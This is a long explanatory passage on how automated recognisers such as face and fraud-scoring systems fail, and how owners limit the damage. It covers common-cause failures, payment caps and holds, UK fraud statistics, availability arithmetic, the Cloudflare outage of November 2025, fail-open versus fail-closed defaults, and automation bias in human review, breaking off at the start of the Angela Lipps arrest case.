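Two systems with the same average error rate can have very different numbers of errors on their worst days. Suppose a company has 500 doors, and each door's lock has an independent 0.1% chance of failing open on any given day. On average, one lock fails every two days, and five or more fail on the same day only about once in 16 years.

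Now suppose that one recogniser controls all 500 doors and has a 0.1% chance each day of a fault that opens them all. The average is still one door every two days, but on one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years, all 500 doors open at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components assumed to be independent, or causes them to make errors. Such a fault can also shut every door, for instance if a bad file gives every face a score of zero.

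The damage grows faster than the number of doors. A company can send a guard to one open door, but it probably does not have enough spare guards for 500. A trick that works at one door will also work at the other 499, so a thief can choose the door that leads to the most valuable things.

*Planning for Mistakes* explains why owners tend to underestimate this. A train's axles break largely independently of each other, so an engineer can calculate how much safety a spare adds, but copies of a program all fail on the same inputs. Even programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification often share bugs, and models that learned from the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Splitting the doors between recognisers from two suppliers should help, but probably less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest.

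A shared model has advantages. Staff are more likely to notice 500 open doors than one, and a single repair fixes them all. A company can also test one recogniser more thoroughly than 500 different locks, which may lower the average error rate. Not every fault affects the whole fleet. If only a tenth of the faults in this example did, all the doors would open together about once in 27 years, which may or may not be acceptable depending on what they protect.

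### Caps on amounts and rates

A cap limits the damage even when the owner's estimate of the error rate is badly wrong. If a bank releases no more than €100,000 an hour to new payees, a ten-hour fault can cost at most €1 million on those transfers, even if every one is fraudulent. The software that enforces the cap only has to add up amounts, so it can keep working when the recogniser fails.

Amount caps mainly stop large frauds. In 2025, almost half a million scams through Faster Payments led to losses of £460.9 million, a little over £900 each on average, according to UK Finance figures cited by Frontier Economics. Fewer than 200 scams went through CHAPS, the British system for large same-day payments, but they led to losses of £17.6 million, an average of at least £88,000 each. A £10,000 cap would stop a CHAPS scam of average size but not a Faster Payments one. In a survey for the PSR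 (2025), most people who had experienced authorised push payment (APP) fraud reported amounts of up to £200.

Criminals can also divide a large sum into smaller ones. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams, and Frontier Economics found some evidence of criminals persuading victims to make several small payments instead of one large one. A daily limit on each customer's total payments addresses this on a single account, but it doesn't stop a criminal from taking €400 from each of a thousand people.

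A limit on payment size obstructs honest customers when they pay a deposit on a house or buy a car. They need a way to request an exception, but a customer who believes a criminal's story will request one too. A rate cap delays people who have done nothing unusual but happen to pay at a busy time. At a door, a cap of ten entries a minute would stop a crowd from entering because of a fault, but it would also create a queue at nine every morning.

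### Staged release and separate groups

In a staged release, the owner gives a new version of the recogniser control over a small share of the actions before extending it to the rest. If the faulty version in the worked example had handled only 1% of transfers, the ten-hour loss would have been €1,600. A staged release also makes honest customers wait longer for improvements, including a version that stops a fraud already in progress.

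A staged release can miss errors that take a long time to appear. Blocked customers complain within hours, so a day's trial will probably reveal a version that refuses too many people. A version that lets too many frauds through is much harder to spot. Frontier Economics found that victims of scams between April and December 2023 had reported 80% of the eventual value within six months. An owner who waited for most of the evidence would therefore have to run each stage for half a year. A staged release also gives no protection when criminals change their methods and the software stays the same.

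Dividing a system into separate groups limits how far a fault can spread at any time. The company could divide its 500 doors into ten groups of 50, each with its own server and configuration file, so that one bad file would affect only 50 doors. Cloudflare separates its customers' traffic into groups for the same reason. The company would then have ten systems to maintain, and known errors would remain longest in the groups updated last. If all ten groups run the same model, they will still accept the same impostor.

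Groups with different controls create another problem, because criminals can look for the group with the weakest controls. British payment firms, for example, each run their own fraud controls. In 2023, scam money as a share of all payments received was 25 to 40 times as high at the firms with the highest rates as at those with the lowest. Differences between their customers may explain part of this. But firms outside the voluntary refund code tended to have the highest rates, and Frontier Economics says some of them may have less mature controls.

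### Holds and the British power to delay payments

UK law lets banks hold a suspicious transfer. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) notes that a bank previously had to complete a payment by the end of the business day after it received the order. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 allow up to 72 hours more. They came into force on 30 October 2024, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*.

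The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions:

- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must establish them by the end of the next business day.
- It may hold the payment only to contact the payer, the police or another relevant party, and for no longer than this requires.
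- The hold must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.
- The bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless the law forbids this or the bank comes to suspect the payer.

For a payment ordered on a Monday, the bank therefore has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to decide. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates, but not card payments that the seller initiates.

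A high fraud score can count towards the grounds for suspicion, because the FCA tells banks to take account of their fraud-detection technology. But the suspicion needs an objective factual basis, and an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further. A bank that held every unusual payment until Friday would break two of the conditions.

The payer's money stays in her account and earns interest, but she cannot spend it. If the delay makes her late with a credit card bill, the bank has to cover the interest and charges, but it does not have to compensate her for a missed investment. Consumers in the PSR's survey said they would accept slightly slower payments in return for safety, though a delay of four business days is more than slight.

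A bank needs grounds for suspicion to place a hold like this, so the hold doesn't help when the recogniser confidently gives a fraud a low score and nothing else looks wrong. A short hold on every first payment to a new payee would cover that case, but it would delay far more honest people. Delay also helps more against some scams than others. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the PSR, notes that purchase and impersonation scams typically rely on hurrying the victim, whereas victims of investment scams are unlikely to decide quickly. A few days may be enough for someone to realise that a call from the tax office was fake, but will rarely be enough for someone who has trusted a false adviser for months.

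Nobody has published a measure of how much fraud the delay power prevents. When a member of Parliament asked in June 2026 how often banks had used it in 2025, the Treasury minister Rachel Blake (2026), in *Payments*, said her department does not collect this data. The FCA expects banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and its outcome, and planned to consult on permanent monitoring once it knew what data they held. Frontier Economics excluded the delay law from their evaluation. One payment firm told them that after it introduced holds, its losses were about half what it had forecast. The same programme also included new machine-learning models, clearer warnings and better monitoring of incoming money, so the effect of the holds alone is unknown.

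### A second authoriser

A second authoriser is another person or system that must approve the action before it goes ahead. It adds protection only to the extent that it draws on different information from the first check. Suppose the first check misses 10% of frauds. If the second also misses 10% and its errors are independent, only 1% of frauds pass both. But if the second authoriser is a person who sees the same screen and the same low fraud score, she may approve 80% of the frauds that the first check missed, letting through 8% of all frauds.

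A second approval also takes staff. At three minutes each, 2,000 transfers an hour would keep 100 clerks busy, so a bank has to reserve second approvals for large or unusual transfers. As with a cap, everything below the chosen amount goes through on one approval. At a building entrance, everyone would have to wait if a guard had to admit each visitor through a second, inner door.

For a transfer between banks, the receiving bank is well placed to be a second authoriser because it can see when an account opened last week starts collecting money from strangers. It had little financial reason to look until 7 October 2024, when British payment firms became required to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Frontier Economics report that many firms then improved their monitoring of incoming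 payments. But firms said they still had difficulty sharing data in real time, which the FCA encourages but does not require, so the two banks often decide without each other's information.

In the first year after the change, the monthly value of APP scams through Faster Payments was on average 21% below its level in April to December 2023, a reduction of £73 million over the year. For every million pounds that customers sent, losses fell from £181 to £116. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut them by more than 23%. Frontier Economics take this pattern as evidence that the refund rule was a key cause of the fall. The pattern is suggestive, but firms with unusually high rates in one period would tend to improve in the next anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison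 group.

Criminals may also have shifted to APP scams that send money abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses to these scams rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The firms' extra costs came to between £44 million and £56 million a year. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, its costs would exceed the measured benefit by between £10 million and £22 million a year. Frontier Economics also adds an assumed fall of £18 million a year in scams that victims had not yet reported, which brings the net benefit to between minus £4 million and plus £8 million a year, before counting any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

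UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP fraud in 2025, which seems to contradict this. However, it counts each case in the year the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment took place. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 total therefore probably happened before the rule existed.

### Payee-name checks and the limits of warnings

Before a British customer sends money to a new payee, her bank usually compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. If this check, called Confirmation of Payee, finds a difference, the bank warns her, and she decides whether to continue. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR)'s *I’ve fallen victim to an APP scam, what should I do?* explains that the regulator directed members of the six largest banking groups to introduce the check, and confirmed widespread implementation in July 2020. Those groups covered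 around 90% of transactions. The PSR's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) directed around 400 more firms to offer it, and the service expanded in October 2023 and October 2024. In February 2026, the PSR fined Bank of Ireland UK for missing its deadline.

The European counterpart is called Verification of Payee. *Confirmation of Payee Progress and APP Fraud Mitigation*, a paper from the software vendor Bottomline, links to a 2024 European Payments Council rulebook for it. The British experience is only a rough guide to what Verification of Payee will achieve, because the payment systems and refund rules differ.

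A name check works well when the criminal has to pretend that an account belongs to someone else. If a false invoice claims to come from the customer's builder, the name on the criminal's account will probably not match. The check does not help when a fake online seller gives the real name of the person whose account will receive the money, because the names match and the bank reports no problem. Sometimes the check gives no result, and the customer has to decide without it. The Payments Association, an industry body, lists timeouts, customers who have opted out and accounts that do not exist among the reasons.

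The pattern of British losses is consistent with this. UK Finance reports that losses from invoice scams, impersonation scams and fake orders from a company's chief executive fell to record lows in 2025, unlike losses from scams that often start online, where people pay for goods or services that seem legitimate. It credits industry investment and customer education in general, without singling out the name check. Frontier Economics did not evaluate the name check either, but thinks much of its effect probably came before 2023, because the largest banks already had it by then.

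A more basic limit of warnings is that they leave the decision to the person the criminal has deceived. She may see a warning about a mismatched name as a formality, particularly if the criminal has told her to expect it. Axiom Economics add that by the time people reach the payment screen, some are committed to the purchase and want to finish quickly.

The design of the screen still matters. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) gave British adults three payment tasks in a simulated banking app and rewarded them for making genuine payments and avoiding fraudulent ones. One payment in three was fraudulent, and 8,958 people completed all three tasks. The control group saw warnings similar to those banks already used.

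Adding messages about the money at risk reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%. The effect was no longer significant when the fraud came third, which suggests that people had already stopped paying attention. Another version, which showed warnings mainly on suspicious payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone, reduced the share by 81%, and by 94% when the fraud came third. Risk-based warnings without the buttons had a much weaker effect, so the buttons seem to have mattered more than the warnings.

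These effects would almost certainly be smaller in a real bank. The materials contained clues to the fraud, no criminal was on the phone explaining the clues away, and a third of the payments were fraudulent, compared with about £116 in every million pounds on Faster Payments. For some participants, the app also identified risky payments without error, which no recogniser can do. Axiom Economics note that relatively little research has examined whether such measures work outside experiments.

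Refusing the payment does not always protect a deceived customer, because she can send the money through another bank. Payment firms raised this with the FCA, which confirmed that a bank may use the delay to try to talk her out of paying. Several firms told Frontier Economics that their specialist teams often have to speak to such customers directly to get them to reconsider, which the firms called "breaking the spell".

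## What it costs to make an action wait for a model

A bank that holds a payment or asks for a second approval delays the payment on purpose. An inline recogniser can also delay an action by accident, because the action can't happen until the recogniser's answer arrives. For example, if a network cable fails, even a perfectly accurate recogniser that controls a door can leave employees stuck outside.

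### Adding up the downtime

Availability is the share of time during which a system does its job when someone needs it. A part is a hard dependency if the system stops whenever the part stops, and a soft dependency if the system can carry on without it. AWS's *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the formula for a system with n hard dependencies, counting the system's own equipment as one of them:

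availability = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

A staff entrance might have a lock controller that is available 99.95% of the time, which leaves the door out of service for about 4.4 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The owner then adds a face recogniser on a remote server and a network link to reach it, each available 99.9% of the time. If the door needs all three, its availability falls to 0.9995 × 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.75%, and it is out of service for about 22 hours a year, five times as long. At the badge door, the recogniser only puts a note on the guard's screen, which makes it a soft dependency, so the downtime stays at 4.4 hours.

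The multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently. If their failures always overlapped, the door would be down for only 8.8 hours. The total also doesn't show when the outages happen, and an hour's outage at nine on a Monday morning does far more harm than one on a Sunday night. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations usually give only a rough order of magnitude. The safer conclusion is that a system with fewer dependencies fails less often.

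An inline recogniser does the most damage to systems that were very reliable without it. AWS lists 99.999% as a common availability goal for cash machine transactions, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If every withdrawal had to wait for a fraud recogniser with 99.9% availability, downtime would rise to almost nine hours. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule of thumb used by Google engineers, the "rule of the extra 9", under which a service that aims for 99.99% needs each of its critical dependencies to reach 99.999%. A typical service has five to ten such dependencies, and together they should account for no more than about half of the permitted downtime. Each dependency counts only once, however many parts of the service rely on it. If the door already needed the network link to check badge numbers, the link's downtime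 would already be counted, and the recogniser would add only its own 8.8 hours.

When a supplier doesn't publish an availability figure, the owner can estimate it by dividing the average time between failures by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A recogniser that runs for six weeks between failures and takes an hour to repair is available 99.9% of the time. If each repair takes a day, availability falls to 97.7%, or about 200 hours of downtime a year, so fast repair can matter as much as reliable software.

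AWS describes a second measure of availability, the share of valid requests that succeed. By this measure, a false reject counts as a failure, just like an outage. If the equipment works 99.75% of the time and the recogniser wrongly refuses 1% of employees, about 12 or 13 of every 1,000 entry attempts will fail. About ten of those are recognition errors, which an owner who monitored only whether the server was running would miss.

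### Slow answers, timeouts and retries

A late answer can be as bad as none, and the average response time doesn't show how many answers are late. A recogniser that answers 99 requests out of 100 in a tenth of a second and takes ten seconds over the other one has an average of about 0.2 seconds. If the door's request times out after two seconds, 1% of entries fail, ten times the 0.1% expected from 99.9% availability. The owner therefore needs to know how long the slowest 1% or 0.1% of answers take.

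Slow answers become more common when a decision needs several pieces of information. A fraud recogniser might look up the account's age, recent payments and the payee's history in separate databases. If it needs five lookups and each is independently slow 1% of the time, 4.9% of payments (1 − 0.99⁵) have to wait.

A timeout is how long a system waits for an answer before giving up. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains how the company usually chooses one. A team decides what share of requests it is willing to abandon when nothing is wrong, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of answers normally arrive. A bank with 2,000 transfers an hour would then stop waiting for the recogniser on about 48 transfers a day, even while it was working normally. A longer timeout would reduce that number, but during an outage every customer would wait that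 long before the default applied, and the waiting requests would use up memory and connections that the server needs for other work.

Timeouts can also cause failures that seem to come from the model. The Amazon engineer describes a system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds. A few requests failed after each software release because new servers first had to open a secure connection, which took longer than the timeout.

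When a request fails, software often tries again. This works well for a brief fault, but retries make an overload worse. In Amazon's example, a request passes through five layers of software before it reaches a database, and each layer makes three attempts. The load on the database can grow to 3⁵, or 243, times its normal level. Amazon's engineers prefer to retry at only one layer, wait longer after each failure and add random delays so that the retries do not all arrive together. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends a maximum number of retries, because a backlog can keep a system failing. Employees at a door will not follow these rules. If the camera does not respond, they step back and try again, and hundreds of them may be doing this at nine in the morning.

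Retrying a payment carries an added risk that asking the recogniser for a second score does not, because a timeout does not prove that the payment failed. If a bank instructs the payment network to send €4,000 and receives no reply, the money may already have left, and a second instruction could send it again. Amazon's solution is to make the operation idempotent, so repeating it has no further effect. The bank can do this by giving each transfer a unique reference and having the network ignore any transfer whose reference it has already processed.

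Careless programming can turn an advisory recogniser into an inline one. At the badge door, a programmer might make the controller request the face comparison and wait for the result before releasing the lock. A slow recogniser would then delay everyone, even though its result doesn't affect who gets in. Treynor and colleagues recommend asynchronous requests for parts that are not critical, so that the main system carries on without waiting. The controller should release the lock as soon as it has checked the badge, and the guard's note can arrive later.

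### What comes with the recogniser

A single availability figure for "the recogniser" covers several parts, any of which can stop the action while the model itself is as accurate as ever:

- A face recogniser needs a working camera, a clean lens and enough light.
- A fraud recogniser needs feature data, the facts it uses to score a payment, such as how many transfers the customer has made in the past hour. If the database stops, there is nothing to score. If the software fills the gaps with zeros, the recogniser scores a customer who does not exist.
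- Developers replace the model from time to time, and the new file may not load, may need more memory or may produce scores on a different scale.
- The configuration holds the threshold, the list of features and the list of enrolled people, and a mistake in any of these can refuse everyone.
- If a supplier runs the model in the cloud, the action also depends on the internet connection and the supplier's own systems.

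These surrounding parts may cause more outages than the model does. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined the failures of one of the largest and oldest machine-learning systems at Google. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a program across many computers. This is an old study of one system at one company, but it suggests that many outages would still happen with a more accurate model.

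The model makes some of the usual repairs harder. When an ordinary program misbehaves, engineers can often restore the previous version. Murphy and Underwood point out in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that data determines a learned system's behaviour as much as code does, so engineers have to work out whether to restore the program, the model or the data. Customers who use a model in the cloud often cannot tell which version produced an answer. This could be serious for a recogniser, because a threshold chosen for one version may admit too many strangers, or too few employees, when used with the next.

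Murphy and Underwood also cite a 2024 survey in which half of the responding practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in production. Many of their examples concern language models, whose answers are hard to check automatically. A face recogniser should be easier to monitor, because its owner can submit the same two stored photographs every minute and raise an alarm if the score changes or arrives late. This check would detect a dead server or a changed model, but not a dirty camera lens.

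### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

The faulty configuration file behind Cloudflare's outage came from a program that ran every five minutes. The program queried a database for a table's columns and wrote them into the file as features. The query specified the table's name but not its database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see an underlying copy of the table. The query then began returning duplicate rows, which took the file past its limit of 200 features.

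The limit was reasonable because it let the software reserve a fixed amount of memory in advance. But the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, had no way to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed when it received one.

The older proxy kept running but gave scores of zero, which customers' blocking rules treated as the sign of a bot. In effect, the rules failed closed even though the proxy had failed open. If the proxy had marked the score as missing, each customer could have decided what to do without a score.

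The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. The engineers were updating the database machines gradually, which normally limits the damage from a mistake, but here it meant that the program produced a good file or a bad one depending on which machine answered. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes how a site could respond at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and respond again at 11:45. Cloudflare's staff already suspected an attack, and they became more suspicious when the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence.

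The failure spread to services that had no obvious need for a bot score. Cloudflare Access, which companies use to check employees' identities before letting them into internal applications, relied on the same proxy. Access failed closed, meaning it blocked new logins rather than letting them through unchecked. From the start of the outage until 13:05, most people who tried to log in got an error page, though those already logged in could keep working.

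Most customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard where they control their Cloudflare settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test that a visitor is human, which had failed too. A customer whose rule was blocking genuine visitors might therefore have been unable to turn it off. The company's email filter lost access to a list of suspicious internet addresses and detected less spam, but it kept delivering mail because it could work without the list.

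At 13:05, engineers made Access and a data store called Workers KV bypass the newer proxy and fall back to the earlier version. That version had the same fault but with milder effects, and errors fell. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the bot file was the trigger. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and installed an old, working one across the network at 14:30.

Recovery then caused another failure when a backlog of login attempts, enlarged by retries, overwhelmed the dashboard from about 14:40 until engineers added capacity at around 15:30. The last affected services returned to normal at 17:06.

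Some customers redirected their visitors around Cloudflare instead of waiting for it to recover. ThousandEyes saw the first websites do this at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. These owners had chosen to fail open, which made their sites reachable again but without Cloudflare's bot filter or its nearby copies of pages. When the social network X switched at around 13:40, the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some sites stayed away from Cloudflare for a day or longer, and a hurried bypass can leave a site unprotected long after the outage has ended. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had improvised, including who approved the changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

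The main disruption lasted about three hours, from 11:28 to 14:30. A website with a 99.99% availability target would have used up nearly three and a half years of permitted downtime. In its December 2025 repair plan, Cloudflare put the duration at about two hours and ten minutes, which would be about two and a half years' worth.

### Cloudflare's repairs

A second outage, on 5 December 2025, affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. This time the cause was a change engineers made to a security tool while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a framework for building websites. Both changes reached the whole network within seconds.

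Cloudflare moved this fast because bots and attackers change their methods quickly. It already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it did not do the same with configuration changes. According to Cloudflare's May 2026 account, a tool called Snapstone now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if errors rise. The company expects this to stop a repeat of the November fault while it affects only a small percentage of traffic.

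Before Cloudflare settled on failing stale and then open, its engineers had identified two defaults that could have prevented most of the harm. The program that read the file could have fallen back on validated values, at worst losing the model's latest adjustments. If that didn't work, the proxy could have let traffic through with a passable classification when the bot module crashed. The second default is more useful because it works whatever causes the crash, including faults nobody has anticipated.

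Cloudflare is also dividing its services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One copy of Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, handles only free customers and receives new versions first. In one week, Cloudflare started the release process for Workers more than 50 times. A faulty version should now break the service for only a small percentage of free customers before the system withdraws it. This reduces the total harm but puts more of the risk on free customers.

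Cloudflare also changed how its own staff get access during an outage. Its engineers use its security products to protect their internal tools, so an outage could lock them out of the tools they needed to end it. Only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services and, on 7 April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff. A building has the same problem if the key that overrides its face recogniser is kept behind the door the recogniser controls.

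New coding rules require programs to check that the data they receive is in the expected state. An AI reviewer flags code that may break the rules, and a person then has to examine the flagged code.

The evidence for these repairs is Cloudflare's own account, and the company has an interest in reassuring its customers. ThousandEyes' measurements support Cloudflare's description of when the outage began, how it fluctuated and which component failed, but they cannot show whether the new defaults work. The drill is better evidence than a written plan, although staff probably do better in an exercise they expect than in a real outage that surprises them.

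### Choosing a default

Treynor and colleagues show why the default has to take effect automatically. In their worked example, a service with a target of 99.99% can be down for 53 minutes a year. Allowing for its dependencies and the expected number of faults leaves about 17 minutes for each full outage. Detecting the outage takes two minutes and getting an engineer to start work takes five, which leaves ten minutes for the repair. They conclude that a service that needs a person to switch it to a backup has probably already missed its target.

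A simple comparison of costs can guide the choice between failing open and failing closed. Let p be the share of attempts that the system should refuse, L the loss from wrongly letting one through, and R the loss from wrongly refusing an honest one. Failing open costs less on average if:

p × L < (1 − p) × R

With the earlier invented figures of €800 lost per fraud and €5 per honest customer refused, failing open and failing closed cost the same when about 0.6% of attempted transfers are fraudulent. If 1% are fraudulent, failing open costs €8 per transfer and failing closed about €4.95, so the bank should block the transfers. If only 0.1% are fraudulent, failing open costs €0.80 and failing closed almost €5, so the bank should let them through.

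These quantities can change during the outage. R grows with time, because a five-minute delay barely affects an honest customer but a day's delay could make her late with the rent. The value of p rises if criminals learn that the filter is off, and they may be able to switch it off themselves. If a door opens whenever the camera stops responding, a thief can get in by cutting the camera's cable. An entrance should therefore not fail open in response to anything a person outside can cause.

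A bank could set different defaults for different payments. It could release small transfers to payees the customer has paid before and stop large transfers to new ones. The bank would still lose money to some small frauds, but most honest customers would notice nothing.

Failing stale avoids much of this dilemma, but only if there is a saved version to use. A saved model can score a new face, and a saved staff list can still identify most employees. But if the server has crashed, there is no saved answer for a payment the customer has just requested. A system that fails stale therefore needs a second default for when the saved version is missing or too old.

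Treynor and colleagues describe a system that uses saved data until the data is out of date, and then fails closed. How long the data should be trusted depends on how quickly the facts change. If 100 people leave a company each year, a day-old staff list wrongly includes 0.3 former employees on average, and a month-old list includes about eight. Few of them would try to get in, and a limit of about a day would keep the risk small without locking everyone out during a short outage.

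The party that chooses the default is often not the one it harms. A bank that blocks every payment protects itself from refund claims, but its customers pay their bills late. The British refund rule may strengthen the incentive to block payments, because banks now bear most of the cost when they let a refundable scam through. The table shows whom each default harms and gives a reasonable choice for each action.

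| Action | Harmed if it fails open | Harmed if it fails closed | Harmed if it fails stale | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a building | Occupants and the owner, if an intruder gets in | Employees left outside, and their employer | Occupants, if someone recently dismissed gets in | Stale for a short time, then closed |
| Leaving a building | The owner, if a thief gets out | Everyone inside, especially in a fire | People inside who are missing from the saved list | Open |
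| Releasing a payment | The defrauded customer, or whoever must refund her | Honest payers, and payees waiting for their money | Victims of frauds newer than the saved model | Stale, then closed for large or unusual payments and open for small, familiar ones |
| Filtering web traffic | The site's owner and users, if harmful bots get through | Genuine visitors, and the owner who loses their custom | The site's owner, if newer bots get through | Stale, then open |

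## When the recogniser only advises a person

Many owners avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by giving the decision to a person, such as a bank clerk. But if she releases every payment that scores low and refuses every payment that scores high, the recogniser still controls the action, and a wrong score does as much harm as it would without her.

### How advice becomes a decision

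Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. One cause is that reviewers usually see the machine's answer before forming their own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* by asking 343 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some pairs were labelled "same" or "different", and the researchers attributed the labels to either a computer or a person. Other volunteers saw no labels.

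The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels, so they were still looking at the faces. However, the labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, like a change in the threshold T. A reviewer who sees "same" will therefore accept more true matches and more false ones. Labels attributed to a person had as much influence as those attributed to a computer, even though the volunteers trusted people less at this task.

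Lack of time makes this worse. Suppose a clerk has to clear 200 flagged payments in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. If a call to the customer takes ten minutes, she could make at most 48 calls, and only by ignoring the other 152 payments. She therefore has little information besides the score for most of the payments.

She may also expect more blame for overriding the machine than for agreeing with it. If she releases a payment with a high score and it turns out to be fraudulent, the log will record that she ignored a warning. A customer whose honest payment she refuses will complain to someone else, and the log will record that she followed the system.

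Even a little extra work can discourage disagreement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for good performance had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it. A bank that makes its clerks write a justification only when they disagree with the score may therefore get more agreement without better decisions.

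### Removing the suggestion

A recogniser is advisory only if the person using it could still decide with it switched off. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, applies the same test to police work by asking what reliable evidence would still connect the suspect to the crime if someone deleted the suggested name from the case file.

Comparing the same photographs again is not an independent check. The software chose the candidate because the two faces look alike, so a detective who compares them will see a resemblance too. Putting the candidate's photograph in a line-up has the same flaw, because a witness may pick out the person who looks most like the criminal, and the software chose the candidate for that same resemblance.

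Suppose a search produces 100 names and half of them are right (these figures are invented). A detective who compares photographs might confirm 45 of the 50 right names and 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so 40% of the names he confirms are wrong. If he instead checks where each person was on the day of the crime, he might confirm the same 45 right names but only two wrong ones, so about 4% of the names he confirms are wrong. This evidence is independent even though he may have used the match to decide whose whereabouts to check, because a lookalike's whereabouts have nothing to do with her face.

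A person who passes the test today may fail it later. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI software to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the fall. But a guard who has relied on a face recogniser for two years could similarly have become worse at checking badges.

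### When people improve on the machine

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five face-matching experiments in which participants saw the answers of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. Participants did better with this help than without it, but consistently worse than the system did alone. They often left its errors uncorrected, even on pairs that most people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

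A short calculation shows why this is common. Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and o the share of its right answers that they overrule. With two possible answers, the accuracy of the person and machine together is:

a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

Human review raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × o, where a is the recogniser's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that people correct, and o is the share of its right answers that they overrule. If the recogniser is right 70% of the time and people correct half its errors, review still helps when they overrule up to 21% of its right answers. If it is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 2.6%. A reviewer therefore has less room to improve on a more accurate recogniser, unless she has information that it lacks.

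*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found the same pattern across many tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 where people alone were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI alone was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no reliable difference.

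In two of the experiments the AI system was 73% accurate, but people working with it beat that accuracy in only one. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They could barely tell a fake review from a real one, so they lacked the knowledge to judge the AI's suggestions that the people classifying birds had.

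These averages cover experiments with different systems, most of which are now old. The strongest recent evidence of a benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden, where a trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be chance, but the result shows that the reduced workload did not lead to noticeably more missed cancers.

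The radiologists could read a scan without the software, and the score determined how much attention each scan received. A bank could likewise use a fraud score to give the riskiest transfers to two clerks. These examples provide little evidence about a guard who compares unfamiliar faces on a small screen.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo police.

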